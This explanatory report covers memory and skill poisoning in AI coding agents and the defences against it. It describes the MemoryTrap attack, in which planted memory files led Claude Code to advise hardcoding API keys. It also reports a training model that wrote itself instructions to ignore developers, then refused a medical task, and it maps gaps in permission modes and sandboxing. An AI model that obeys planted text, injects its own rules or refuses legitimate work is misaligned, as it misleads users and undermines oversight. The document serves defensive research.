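Cisco disclosed an attack, known as MemoryTrap, that worked on Claude Code. When Claude Code installed a malicious project's packages with the user's approval, a script replaced Claude's memory notes for every project on the machine. The script also changed the global settings so that the attacker's text could reach Claude before each prompt.

The researchers first stored a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a fixed phrase, and Claude obeyed it on every prompt. They then stored insecure practices. When they asked where to keep an API key (a password that lets a program use an online service), Claude recommended writing it into a source file that goes into the project's shared history. It advised against the usual safer methods and gave no warning.

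The poisoned text reached every project and session on that machine and survived reboots. Idan Habler, one of the researchers, later told Help Net Security that a poisoned memory might also spread to other users and to subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. He was warning about shared memory in general, and Cisco's disclosure doesn't report testing this.

Before version 2.1.50, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of each memory file into the system prompt, where text carries the most authority. That version took user memories out of the system prompt. In *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, published by OWASP, a non-profit that writes security guidance, a Cisco researcher calls this the right fix for the path they had found. The change gives a poisoned note less authority but doesn't stop a script from writing one. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts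 the user of the machine, including scripts running under the user's account, and that users are responsible for vetting what they install.

In MemoryTrap, the script, not an agent, wrote the attacker's text straight into the memory files, so no model had to select it, reword it or drop its source. Cisco showed that a shipped agent obeyed its own memory files across sessions, which is the second half of the path in the setup example. The attack didn't test whether Claude would have copied the same advice from a web page.

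### A model that wrote instructions to itself

In December 2026 the consultancy Convective wrote that an agent's own notes "are now a documented prompt injection path". This statement is based mainly on a misalignment report by OpenAI's alignment team, updated on 16 September 2026, about self-generated prompt injections in compaction summaries.

Convective's *AI Agent Memory Poisoning* describes a report about an unreleased model that, during training, occasionally wrote instructions to itself in its compaction summaries. One summary contained an instruction to ignore all messages from the developer, and another gave the model a persona without a chatbot's usual limits. A third limited the answer to 30 words and prohibited tool use. When the model continued from these summaries, it ignored the first two instructions and followed the third, answering a medical research task with a short refusal.

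In this case an agent did write the instructions, and no attacker was involved. According to Convective, OpenAI called the behaviour extremely rare and linked it partly to a bug in how summaries ended. OpenAI found no instances of it in the final training run. The case is therefore evidence about a model in training rather than a product in use.

OpenAI's case also supports only part of Convective's claim. The model made up the 30-word limit itself, so the case doesn't show that text from a web page or an email can get into a summary and come back as a rule. Dabirsiaghi's tests on coding agents' summarising prompts are better evidence for that. OpenAI's case does show that the dull instruction, which resembles the line about the supplier's package server, worked while the dramatic ones failed.

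Convective's remedy is to allow facts in summaries but never rules. This would exclude the 30-word limit but not the claim about ABC Travel Support, which would count as a fact.

Compaction can also drop a limit the user set, as reportedly happened to the email agent that deleted messages. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* warns that this can happen in Claude Code. If a limit has to hold, it recommends a fixed rule that blocks the action.

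### Can a coding agent rewrite its own skills?

An agent that can freely edit its skill files can turn text from a page into instructions without anyone's approval. The flyingpenguin blog post *AI Loading Unsigned Markdown is a Context-Trust Defect* claims that Claude Code protects its settings file from the agent's commands but doesn't protect its skill files this way. The post responds to *We Added a Detection Rule. We Were Not Expecting This*, in which the security company Profero reported that the Claude desktop app starts a Claude process with an option related to skipping permission prompts.

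A skill can run commands on the machine as it loads, according to flyingpenguin. Claude Code also picks up edited skills without a restart, so an agent could write a skill and use it in the same session.

Claude Code has two separate controls over what an agent can write. Permission modes decide whether an action needs approval, while the sandbox has the operating system limit what a command can reach once it runs. The claim about settings and skills concerns the sandbox, but the permission rules also matter, and they do cover skills. In the September 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation, the project folder that holds both settings and skills is a protected path. The only exception is a subfolder for working copies of code. What happens when Claude tries to write to a protected path depends on the mode:

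| Permission mode | Claude's writes to protected paths |
|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic acceptance of ordinary edits | The user has to approve them |
| Planning | Allowed if the session can bypass permissions; otherwise a second model or the user decides |
| Auto | A second model decides |
| Pre-approved tools only | Refused |
| Bypass permissions | Allowed |

By November, Anthropic had added exceptions to the protected folder. Skills aren't among the exceptions listed in the documentation, though the list is introduced with "such as" and may be incomplete. The protection of skills may be fairly new. brewpirate's *Permission modes*, a set of unofficial notes from no later than May 2026, says that writes to the skills folder go through without a prompt because Claude routinely changes those files.

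The claim holds up better for the sandbox. According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, commands can write to the working directory by default, which normally includes a project's skills. One sandbox mode runs such commands without asking for approval, even where an edit with Claude's file tools would need it. Anthropic also offers a separate sandbox that encloses the whole program. By default, it blocks writes to the project's folders for custom commands and subagents, but not to the folder for skills.

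An optional setting gives settings files some extra protection by making Claude's file tools refuse to edit them in every permission mode, including the one that bypasses permissions. So the blog post is right that settings are better guarded than skills, but wrong if it means that skills have no guard. That guard is weak, though, because a user who approves one write to the folder can, with the same answer, allow all further writes there for the session.

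Two other kinds of machine-written instruction have less protection than skills. In the November documentation, Claude's automatic memory notes are exempt from the protected-path rule in ordinary sessions. A CLAUDE.md guidance file in a project's main folder isn't on the protected list, so in auto mode Claude can edit it like any other project file.

In auto mode, the second model that reviews Claude's actions also reads the guidance file, CLAUDE.md. Anthropic removes tool results from what that model sees so that a hostile web page can't influence it directly. But if Claude copied a line from the supplier's page into CLAUDE.md, the reviewing model would still see that line.

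The protected-path rule probably wouldn't have stopped MemoryTrap, because Claude only requested permission to install packages, and it was the install script that wrote to the memory files. The sandbox should have stopped it if the user had turned it on, because the memory files were outside the working directory, and by default the sandbox keeps commands from changing files there.

### Companies that ask to be remembered

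The best evidence of attempts on real users comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and law. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, instructing it to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or cite it in future. The most aggressive prompts included whole passages of advertising for the assistant to store.

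Free tools generate these buttons, which probably explains why so many unrelated companies use them. Microsoft attributes every case to a real business, and one was a security vendor.

These were attempts, and Microsoft didn't measure how many succeeded. It counted different prompts, not clicks or changed memories, so we can't tell from its figures how many people have a planted note. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Microsoft warns that a reader's assistant "may already be compromised", which is possible but goes beyond its data. The count could also be too low. The search Microsoft recommends to other organisations looks for links containing words such as "remember", so it would miss text that is hidden in a page or phrased less openly.

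When such an attempt works, the assistant saves a note based on text the user didn't write, which makes this case closer to the setup example than MemoryTrap is. Some of the notes would be claims, such as that a firm is an authority on its subject, and others would be instructions to prefer the firm. But the company's words arrive as the user's own message, so they are misattributed before the assistant writes anything. Even an assistant that accurately labelled every note with the speaker it saw would attribute these notes to the user.

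Criminals have used skills in attacks, as in the ClawHavoc campaign, but they supplied the skills ready-made, so no agent had to turn something it read into a rule. Neither Cisco nor Forcepoint reports a criminal attack through an agent's memory. In November 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) still introduced memory poisoning as something researchers were warning about.

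The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that attackers aren't doing this, since victims might not recognise it. For example, a company might trace a break-in to packages from a bad server and find the server's address in its setup skill. If the skill doesn't record where the address came from, the investigators may well conclude that one of the company's developers made a mistake.

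## How can a system record where an instruction came from and limit its authority?

Software can track where an instruction came from by labeling every text with its origin on arrival, then labeling whatever a model writes from that text. If a setup skill contains a bad server address, these labels let a person trace the address to the page it came from. They also let an agent check how much authority the address has before using it. The usual principle is that a derived text should have no more authority than its least trusted source, unless someone endorses it.

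### The minimum rule

Suppose that each source has a number, and that higher numbers mean more authority. A skill's label is the lowest number among its sources:

label(skill) = min(labels of its sources).

In the setup example, suppose the user has a label of 3, the project's documents 2 and a web page 0. The agent wrote its skill from the user's request, the project's documents and the supplier's web page, so the skill's label is min(3, 2, 0) = 0. Without the page, it would have been min(3, 2) = 2. If the company's software installs packages only on instructions with a label of at least 2, a later agent could act on the skill written without the page but not on the one written with it. It could still tell the user what the skill written with the page recommends.

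Computer security has used rules like this for decades. In 1977, K. J. Biba of the MITRE Corporation published a model for protecting the integrity, or trustworthiness, of data. Its principle, as Girrens and Wang (2026) summarize it in *SPA*, is that low-integrity data should not influence actions that require higher-integrity inputs. In one version, a program may read low-integrity data, but its own integrity level then drops to match, and it can write only at that level or below. The rule for language models that David C passed on works the same way, lowering a model's privileges to the level of whoever supplied the text.

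The exception is endorsement, where a maintainer approves the supplier's server and the software can then store a copy of the line with the maintainer's authority. Only someone who already has that authority can make this decision, so writing "this is official" on a page doesn't raise the page's label.

A label records how much authority a piece of text has, regardless of whether the text is accurate. An address that the user mistypes still gets a 3, while the correct address on the supplier's page gets a 0.

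### After one web search

To apply the minimum rule, software has to identify which sources a text drew on. This is hard with a language model, because any part of the context can affect any word of the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that software currently has to treat the output as drawing on every input. A single web search then gives a 0 to everything the agent writes afterwards in that session, including a skill that only repeats the project's own documents. Security researchers call this label creep.

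The zeros also spread between sessions, because agents load what earlier agents wrote. If one session in five reads an outside page and each session loads the previous session's notes, the chance that the notes still have a label above 0 after ten sessions is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Once nearly every text has the same label, the label no longer helps anyone decide which texts to trust.

Even with more precise tracking, security checks can sharply reduce how many ordinary tasks an agent completes. Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, tracks each tool result separately, so reading a web page doesn't lower the label of unrelated results. On the AgentDojo security tests, its checks cut the success rate of one standard attack to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version in which later requests reuse earlier results, the checks cut the attack's success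 rate to 0.2%, and task completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%.

Girrens and Wang attribute most of this loss to plans that used outside data for an important action, which many legitimate tasks require. For example, an agent that pays an invoice has to take the account number from the invoice. Better tracking can't recover such a task, because the number's low label is correct. The agent can complete the task only if someone endorses the number.

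### One label for the file or one for each rule

Suppose the setup skill contains nine rules that restate the project's documents and one, about the server, that comes from the supplier's page. If the whole file has a single label, all ten rules get a 0, whereas labeling each rule separately gives a 0 only to the server rule and a 2 to the rest. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes labeling individual memory items for this reason, and contrasts this with designs in which a whole session inherits the worst label.

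Separate labels help only if the software can determine which sources influenced each rule. If a model wrote all ten rules with the supplier's page in its context, the software would still have to label every rule 0 to be safe.

One remedy is to estimate how much each source influenced the output. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes an earlier method of this kind, which reduces label creep by giving outputs more permissive labels. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) applies the idea to stored memory. Its software links each new entry to the entries that influenced it and gives each link a strength, for instance by having a second model estimate it. The software treats an entry as untrusted if a chain of strong links leads from it back to outside content.

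The difficulty is choosing how strong a link must be to count. In one of their simulations, the estimated strength started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each rewriting. By the fifth link it was

0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22,

so a threshold of 0.30 would have missed that link and treated the text as clean. Ouyang and Hou conclude that a system with chains of five links needs a threshold of 0.10 or less. But a lower threshold also counts more sources that hardly mattered, which brings back the label creep.

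A developer could avoid estimating by controlling what the writing model sees. The model would write the nine rules with only the project's documents in its context, and the tenth in a separate run with the supplier's page. The labels would then be right, but the model could no longer compare the page with the documents while writing, and that comparison might have shown that the project doesn't use version 3 of the component.

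The labels also have to affect how a later agent uses the skill. If the agent reads all ten rules together, its context contains text with a label of 0 again. The software could leave out the low-ranked rule or, when the agent acts, check where the values in that action came from.

### What CaMeL tracks within one task

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, makes the second kind of check. It also limits label creep by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

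- A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
- A quarantined model, which has no access to tools, reads untrusted text and extracts specific items from it, such as an address.
- An interpreter runs the plan and tags each value with where it came from and who may read it.
- Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that inspects these tags and allows or denies the call.

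In the setup example, the plan might be to read the supplier's page, extract the server's address and install the packages from that server. An instruction hidden in the page couldn't add a step, because the planning model never reads the page. The page could still supply a bad address, but CaMeL would record the page as the address's source. If a policy required package server addresses to come from the user or the project's documents, CaMeL would block the installation.

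Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it starts, which could reject this plan before any step runs. In their version, a value computed from several others gets the least trusted of their labels, as under the minimum rule.

These tags are attached to values during a single run of a plan. When an agent saves a skill, the file contains only the text unless the software stores the tags too. If the text will outlive the task, the software has to save its tags where the agent can't edit them, restore them when a later session loads the text, and work out new ones whenever a model rewrites the text or merges it with something else.

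Some research systems already do part of this. The tracker in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) saves its record of tainted content in one session and restores it in a later one. SPA stores each result with its label, shows a later planner only a description of the result, and fetches the actual value when the plan runs. When later requests needed a stored result and it was available, they retrieved it 89.9% of the time with the checks on and 95.4% with the checks off.

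Skills pose a further problem for designs like CaMeL and SPA, which stay safe by treating outside text as values to fill into a plan, because a skill is supposed to shape the plan itself. If the planning model can't read skills with a label of 0, the setup skill could supply a server address but couldn't tell the agent what steps to take. Letting the model read them would expose it to text from the web again. The skill can do its normal job safely only if someone has endorsed its steps.

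### What Louck's scheme proves and assumes

In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (June 2026), Yedidel Louck of Ariel University proposes a scheme for memory that lasts across sessions, based on "non-malleable, origin-bound authority". Origin-bound means that a text's authority depends on the channel it arrived through, such as the user's prompt or a web request. Non-malleable means that an attacker can't raise that authority by having the text rewritten or repeated. Louck expresses this as

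D(τ(x)) ⊑ D(x),

where x is a stored text, D gives its label, τ is any series of laundering steps, and ⊑ means "no more trusted than". The laundering steps are an agent summarising the text in its own words, a trusted tool repeating it, and several planted copies seeming to confirm each other.

Under this scheme, untrusted text can inform an answer but can't by itself cause a consequential action, such as a payment or a change of settings. Anything a model or tool produces from that text inherits the lowest label. The agent can act on a value from such text only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user authorises that particular action. In the setup example, the company's register of approved servers and a separate security service might both list the supplier's server. If they didn't, the user would have to approve the installation.

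The proof uses a small formal model with three memory slots, up to two sessions, and a requirement of two confirming sources. A program checked every state the model can reach and found that a defence fails if it judges a text by its wording or by source links that a paraphrase can break. In the failing case, the agent stores an untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on it. The model is also unsafe if the software doesn't fix the origin label when it stores the text. With Louck's full scheme, none of the 3,270 reachable states breaks the security rule. Louck extends the result to larger memories and more sessions by combining a further computer check with an argument by hand.

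All of this assumes that the labels are correct on arrival, that the confirming sources are independent, and that nobody can forge the user's authorisation. In the formal model, paraphrasing a note changes its wording and links but never its origin label. The proof therefore assumes that the software knows which notes came from outside, which is the hardest step to achieve in practice. Louck has the software track what goes into each tool call, but acknowledges that this can miss a value that the language model pieces together from several fragments in its context.

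In tests on eight models without a defence, attacks that used stored text directly succeeded 84% of the time, and laundered attacks 68%. With Louck's scheme, no attacks succeeded, and every legitimate action with enough confirmation was still allowed. A defence modelled on CaMeL did no better than no defence, but Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *PerMIT* that this version treated everything it retrieved from memory as trusted. The result therefore shows what happens when labels don't last beyond the task, and CaMeL with stored labels might do much better.

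The scheme protects actions that depend on a specific value, such as a recipient, a setting or a server address. It probably offers less protection against a skill containing advice to skip a step, such as a slow test, because there is no value to confirm and no action to block.

### How far an approval reaches

PerMIT is a memory system based on endorsement. Its planning agent doesn't see untrusted memory, only a reference to it. When the agent needs the content, the software shows the exact text, its source and the user's instruction to a reviewer, who can be a person or another model. If the reviewer accepts the text, the software makes a new trusted copy and leaves the original untrusted.

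Jiang and colleagues prove that untrusted memory can influence the agent only through this display. Suppose two runs start with the same trusted state, user input and random choices, and differ only in their untrusted content. If the software displays the same things and the reviewer makes the same decisions in both, the agent behaves identically. A proof-checking program verified the core of this result for a single user. The proof doesn't show that the reviewer's decisions are good. In tests on four models, no attack succeeded when a model reviewed each request, but between 0% and 10% succeeded when the reviewer accepted everything.

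An approval in PerMIT covers an exact text and a named tool, but the agent can reuse it without limits on task, purpose or period. If the user approves the supplier's server while setting up version 3 of the component, the agent can use that server for any later installation with the same tool. The approval would then bring back the overly general rule that the label was meant to prevent.

Louck's user authorisation avoids this because it works only once, for one specific action, but the system has to ask the user again next time. A better approval for the setup skill would specify the component and version, and the software would check both before each installation. Jiang and colleagues mention approvals tied to a context but say these would require extending their model.

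### What a signature establishes

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since. It can therefore reveal that someone has altered a skill or added a fake one. It doesn't show what the signer had read before writing the text, or whether the text is correct.

Chen and colleagues summarise the problem as "Authentic provenance is not trustworthy provenance." In their attack on SkillClaw, the authorised system itself wrote the planted behaviour into the skill, so the system's signature on the skill would have been valid.

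Ouyang and Hou tested signatures alone, and signatures combined with links to sources, against three kinds of scripted attack on an agent's memory. Signatures alone stopped only one kind. They didn't stop the attack in which the agent rewrote outside content as its own note, because the agent was authorised to sign. Signatures combined with links stopped all three. The researchers also tested six banking cases in a deliberately vulnerable setup, where attacks succeeded in all six with signatures alone and in none with links added. These tests are too small and artificial to show how often either defence would work in practice, but they confirm that a valid signature doesn't show where a note's content came from.

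For a skill that a system learned from trajectories, Chen and colleagues want the record to include the trajectories that supported each change and those that contradicted it. It should also identify the groups of contributors, the version of the system that wrote the skill, and the exact change to the text. A signature can also protect this record from later tampering.

### Support from several independent users

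With such a record, a system can check how many users support a lesson before it becomes a rule. Chen and colleagues tried a gate that required support from at least three users in three separate groups, rejected a pattern if one contributor or group dominated its evidence, and penalised records with very similar wording. The gate blocked all 25 planted candidates, which had all reached the skill without it. It also accepted the single clean control, a lesson supported by five varied sessions.

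The 25 blocked candidates are weaker support for the gate than they seem, because the evidence for each came from a single group. A gate that requires three groups will always reject such a candidate if it groups the records correctly, and the researchers assumed that it did. The single clean control also provides little information about how often the gate would reject good lessons. A gate that wrongly rejected half of them would still have had a 50% chance of accepting this one.

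The gate counts accounts and groups, not the people behind them, so one person with three accounts that look unrelated would meet the requirement. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it could defeat the gate.

PerMIT has a related feature for shared memory, in which users vote on items, and its mathematics shows how quickly extra accounts weaken such a system. Suppose an item needs N approvals, an attacker controls f accounts, and each honest reviewer has a probability q of catching a bad item. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the chance that a bad item gets all N approvals without an honest rejection is at most

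(1 − q)^(N − f).

With N = 3 and q = 0.8, the risk is 0.8% if the attacker has no accounts, 20% with two and 100% with three. Requiring more approvals helps only if the attacker can't open accounts just as fast, so PerMIT relies on verified identities. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, the risk also rose when honest reviewers tended to make the same mistakes.

Louck's stricter test counts two sources as independent only if they have different verified identities, belong to different organisations or domains, and share no upstream source of information. In an experiment on three models, an attacker who controlled two sources in the same domain succeeded 67% of the time when the software counted each source separately, and never when it treated them as one. An attacker who controlled two independent sources still succeeded 67% of the time, and requiring three sources stopped that attack.

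The ban on shared upstream sources would also catch the honest error of several agents all following the supplier's page, which counting users misses. But to apply the ban, the software would need a record that they had all read the page.

### Unverified by default

Labels and gates can fail, so a system also needs a rule for skills whose history is incomplete. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes that software treat every skill as unverified, even one with a valid signature, until the operator or a process the operator has authorised gives it a higher status. Under this proposal, while an agent uses an unverified skill, a person has to approve every action that the software can't undo.

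The operator sets a skill's status before the session begins, and nobody can raise it until the session ends. The agent also can't change a loaded skill. If it tries, the software asks a person for approval and logs the attempt whether or not the person approves. An approved change produces a new skill, which must be verified again before the next session.

Metere also lists self-generated skills as a separate threat. An agent might write a skill because of its own error or hostile content it had read, then register and use it. He notes that this can happen without a malicious actor, but that the software can't distinguish an error from an attack in operation.

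Metere has a commercial interest in these rules. He works for Enclawed, LLC, and drew them from enclawed, an open-source framework for securing an AI assistant. The rules are still sensible, and they would change the outcome of the setup example. An agent couldn't write the skill and rely on it in the same session, which is possible in Claude Code because it loads edited skills immediately. The next session would treat the skill as unverified, so a person would see the supplier's server before the agent ran code from it, provided the software counts running that code as irreversible.

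But Metere's rules don't require a skill to list its sources, so that person may have only the line itself to go on.

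## Should machine-written instructions be kept out of shipped libraries?

A reviewer who has only the line about the supplier's server can't tell whether it suits every installation. A project that distributes skills could avoid relying on that reviewer by shipping no machine-written instructions. Under such a ban, an agent could still write the setup skill for its own user, but the project couldn't add the skill to its library, even after a person had approved it. None of the projects described below has adopted this exact ban, but some have similar rules, usually for other reasons.

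### What do projects ask of contributors?

Awesome Claude Skills, a public list of links to skills, has the closest rule to a ban. People propose additions through pull requests, which a maintainer accepts or rejects, and these must "not be explicitly generated / submitted with AI-assistance". The maintainers adopted the rule because reviewing the whole codebase of a project that a model both wrote and submitted would be too much work. The rule covers only the submission, so a person can still submit a link to a skill that a model wrote. The maintainers do discourage skills that took only a session or two with Claude Code.

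Superpowers, a skill library for coding agents, allows model-written changes if a person has read them. *Slop PRs*, a 2026 post by its maintainer, reports that Claude Code's official marketplace lists it as having nearly 300,000 installs. Superpowers' *Contributor Guidelines* require a person to review every changed line before submitting, and maintainers close pull requests "that show no evidence of human involvement". Anyone who changes a skill's text must also supply test results from before and after the change.

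The maintainer explains in *Slop PRs* (2026) that Claude drafted the section that gives agents these instructions. A ban that covered guidance files would therefore exclude the text that tells agents to get a person's approval. The same section gives the project's rejection rate for pull requests as 94%. The maintainer published that figure without explaining in the post where Claude got it, so readers have to trust the maintainer.

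Other projects allow AI help with conditions. Agent Skills welcomes it but asks contributors to state that they used it and how much. An AI policy from Scientific Python, written for code, is stricter. A person must have directed the tool and reviewed every line, and must be able to explain the change. A fully autonomous agent may not open the pull request.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) requires machine-written instructions for its contributor site. Under its *Skill Improvement Mandate*, every agent session there must produce both the work and a lesson for future agents. An agent that discovers a workaround or convention must add it to a skill file in the same pull request. The rules exclude one-off notes, obvious knowledge and temporary facts, but the checklist doesn't cover where a lesson came from. The line about the supplier's server would qualify as a workaround. These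 skills guide agents working on one site, so they aren't a shipped library in the full sense, but they do reach other people's agents.

### Drafts, folders and author fields

According to a mid-2026 version of OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, the agent saves new text as a proposal, which becomes a live skill only when the user or the agent applies it. OpenClaw's *Agent Skill Workshop* adds that the agent doesn't run pending proposals. Proposals can't change the skills bundled with OpenClaw or installed from the ClawHub marketplace, so a line from a web page can't reach the shipped skills this way, though it can still reach the skills in the user's own workspace.

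The protection that the proposal step gives that workspace depends on who applies the draft. In mid-2026, OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* described an approval prompt that appeared by default before an agent applied its own proposal. A third-party guide, also called *Skill Workshop*, reports that by release 2026.10.4 the default had become "auto", which lets the agent apply proposals without asking. If the guide is right, the human check became optional within months. The guide adds that the next release removes the setup for reviewing every change.

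OpenClaw's later documentation describes a button that has the agent review earlier conversations and save what it finds. Once a day, the software also shortens one oversized learned skill "without changing its rules". Shortening can still drop a condition such as "only for version 3".

OpenClaw treats personal skills on a shared server differently. According to *Personal library authoring*, they go live after validation and scanning, with no pending draft. A logged-in person has to be taking part in the conversation, and scheduled jobs can't publish. These rules ensure that somebody asked for the skill, but they don't require anyone to read it.

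Flutter, Google's toolkit for building apps, sorts skills by where they came from. Its *Third-Party Agent Skills* requires developers to keep every remotely managed skill in a third-party directory, in a folder named after its repository and with its original licence. Flutter says this is to comply with policies on third-party code. There are four such folders, including one for Superpowers. If a repository turned out to be bad, developers could quickly find all its skills. But they also link each skill into a project's ordinary skills folder, where an agent may see no difference between it and the project's own skills.

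An author field identifies who is responsible for a skill, but not which documents the author used or whether a model wrote the text. Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Agent Skills*, describe a library of 163 research skills, 159 of which have a named author. Their company, K-Dense, is the author of 131, outside contributors wrote 24, and 4 came from Anthropic's public collection.

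The largest of these libraries, presented in *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), contains 216,938 skills. A model compiled most of them (114,565) from journal papers, code repositories, web pages and forums, and the other 102,373 came ready-made from public repositories and ClawHub. For each compiled skill, the software checks that every claim it keeps matches an exact quotation from the source. This makes the claim traceable, but the source may still be wrong or out of date. Sha and colleagues also warn that "Safety screening is not yet in place" and advise against letting unsupervised agents use the library outside a sandbox.

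### Three rules and four cases

A shipped library could choose among three rules. An author rule excludes whatever a model wrote. A source rule excludes whatever draws on untrusted content. An endorsement rule admits any instruction that an authorised person has checked and approved. The rules give different results depending on who writes an instruction and what material the writer used:

| Case | Author rule | Source rule | Endorsement rule |
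|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes from the project's documents | Admits | Admits | Admits if the reviewer approves |
| A model summarises the project's documents | Excludes | Admits | Admits if the reviewer approves |
| A person pastes an instruction from a web page | Admits | Excludes | Admits if the reviewer approves |
| A model turns a web page into an instruction | Excludes | Excludes | Admits if the reviewer approves |

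If the concern is laundering, the author rule gets the two middle cases wrong. It excludes a model's accurate summary of the project's own setup guide, but admits the line about the supplier's server if a developer copied it by hand without the version number, even though later agents would read the same words.

*The Great Agent Skills Land Grab* describes a collection of more than 50 skills that consists of a software architecture website's content in a new format. Agents will read the same advice whether a person or a program did the reformatting. *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class*, from George Washington University's Open Source Program Office, describes a skill by Duncan Brown of Syracuse University that drafts research budgets using Syracuse's rates and the US National Institutes of Health salary cap. If Brown had asked a model to write up the same rates,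 the sources would have been just as good.

An author rule would fit SkillCenter's library badly. It would remove all 114,565 compiled skills, whose claims a reviewer can compare with quotations, and keep any human-written skills among the other 102,373, which skipped the library's quality checks. A source rule could instead remove the 3,130 skills compiled from web pages and the 1,162 from forums, less than 4% of the compiled skills. But journal papers and code repositories are outside text too, so the library would first have to decide which sources to trust.

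The source rule handles all four cases correctly, but that was almost guaranteed because the cases were sorted by source. The rule also has weaknesses that the table doesn't show. Nobody can apply it without a record of sources, and it excludes useful advice, since projects that do use version 3 of the component need the supplier's address.

A model can also make a bad rule from trusted material. Cerruti and colleagues saw models record false permissions without any attacker, and Wang and colleagues' agents learned to obey files from skills derived entirely from tasks the user had authorised. The source rule would have admitted those skills, while the author rule would have kept them out. Authorship is therefore a crude proxy for the source, but it provides some additional information.

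Only the endorsement rule can both admit the supplier's address for projects that need it and reject a bad summary of good documents. However, it depends on the reviewer to spot the problem in every case.

### What a ban would protect

The strongest reason for a ban is that one mistake in a shipped library reaches every user. Some invented figures show what this changes. Suppose that 300,000 users each have their own agent write a setup skill. Each skill has a 1% chance of containing a bad line, and agents obey a bad line on 30% of machines. The expected number of affected machines is

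300,000 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 900.

If everyone installs one shipped skill with the same 1% chance of a bad line, the expected number is still 900, but the actual number will be either zero or about 90,000. Shipping a skill doesn't by itself raise the average harm, but it makes a very large failure possible and gives attackers a much stronger reason to try. A project can also check one skill far more carefully than 300,000 users would check their own, so the chance of a bad line should be well below 1%. Banning machine-written instructions from the library is one way to lower that chance.

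A shipped mistake is also hard to take back. *Skills registry threat models* points out that software often updates skills at the next launch, and that most registries make new versions available at once. The first person to install a bad version is therefore the one who discovers the problem. When a registry is only a list of links, deleting an entry doesn't remove the copies users already have.

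A ban also makes a specific person responsible for the text. If a maintainer asks why the setup skill names this server, a person who wrote the line may remember the supplier's page and the condition about version 3. If an agent wrote it, the agent's session may be gone, and the user who submitted the skill may never have seen the page. People also write more slowly than agents, so reviewers have less to read.

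The ban doesn't need a detector either, provided that contributors are honest. A maintainer can ask who wrote the skill instead of judging whether each sentence looks suspicious. This helps in cases like the setup skill, because a scanner is unlikely to flag a plausible server address.

### Why authorship is hard to check

A contributor can give the wrong answer. Maintainers of ordinary code already have this problem. When Quévremont (2025) added a rule against pull requests from AI assistants to a project's contribution guide, the accompanying note described it as a stopgap until the project found a technical solution. Superpowers added a question to its pull request form about whether a person had reviewed every line. According to *Slop PRs*, this helped only a little, because agents mostly open pull requests from the command line and ignore the form.

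Even on one machine, there may be no reliable record of who wrote a skill. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, the company's agent, Hermes, keeps bundled, downloaded and agent-written skills in one directory and can change any of them. Nous Research counts a skill as agent-created if its name isn't on the lists of bundled and downloaded skills, so a user's handwritten skills count as agent-created too. If the agent rewrites a bundled skill and keeps its name, the skill presumably still counts as bundled.

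Labels showing who wrote each instruction could help keep machine-written ones out of shipped libraries, if the labels stayed with the text. ClawHub's *Agent Provenance* is a skill that has an agent mark each instruction file as written by a person, an agent or both. The agent maintains these labels itself, so they can contain its mistakes. The skill also tells agents to leave provenance tags out of changes they submit to other software projects, because the tags would reveal that an agent was involved. A library's maintainers would then receive the change without the tags they need to enforce a ban.

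A ban also gives contributors a reason to hide a model's involvement, because admitting it would get the skill rejected. Under a disclosure rule, a contributor who admits using Claude loses nothing and may get a closer review. If machine-written skills are banned, the maintainers might end up with the same text and less information about it.

Even honest contributors would need to know what counts as machine-written, because many skills are written partly by people and partly by models. Kassis and colleagues usually start their own skills with a model's draft, then review the text by hand and test the workflow if they have the software it needs. A ban on every skill that began as a model's draft would remove most of the 131 skills they wrote, but exempting thoroughly edited skills would leave very few to remove, and maintainers would have to decide how much editing is enough.

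Banning machine-written instructions from shipped libraries would also not affect local skills. The setup skill in the running example is in one project's folder, so an agent there would install from the supplier's server even if public libraries rejected machine-written text.

### Are machine-written skills worth shipping?

A ban would sacrifice little if skills written by models are useless, but their usefulness seems to depend a great deal on what the model has to work from. On the benchmark that Jiang and colleagues cite, curated skills improved agents' performance and self-generated ones slightly reduced it. The two kinds can differ in their material as well as their author, however. Ni and colleagues' system got large though uneven gains by having a model write skills from records of actual work.

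Sha and colleagues tested whether skills affect performance through their content or only by adding text to the prompt. Four models attempted programming and data tasks with no skills, with three skills retrieved from SkillCenter by keyword search, or with three irrelevant skills of similar length. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 87% of tasks without skills, 83% with the retrieved skills and 84% with the irrelevant ones, so the retrieved skills were about as harmful as the irrelevant ones. For the other three models, the differences between retrieved skills and no skills were small enough to be due to chance.

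The models could already do most of those tasks, so Sha and colleagues also wrote tasks that depended on invented rules, such as an unusual way to calculate a checksum. No model solved any of these without help. The models solved between 72% and 100% of them when given the skill that stated the rule.

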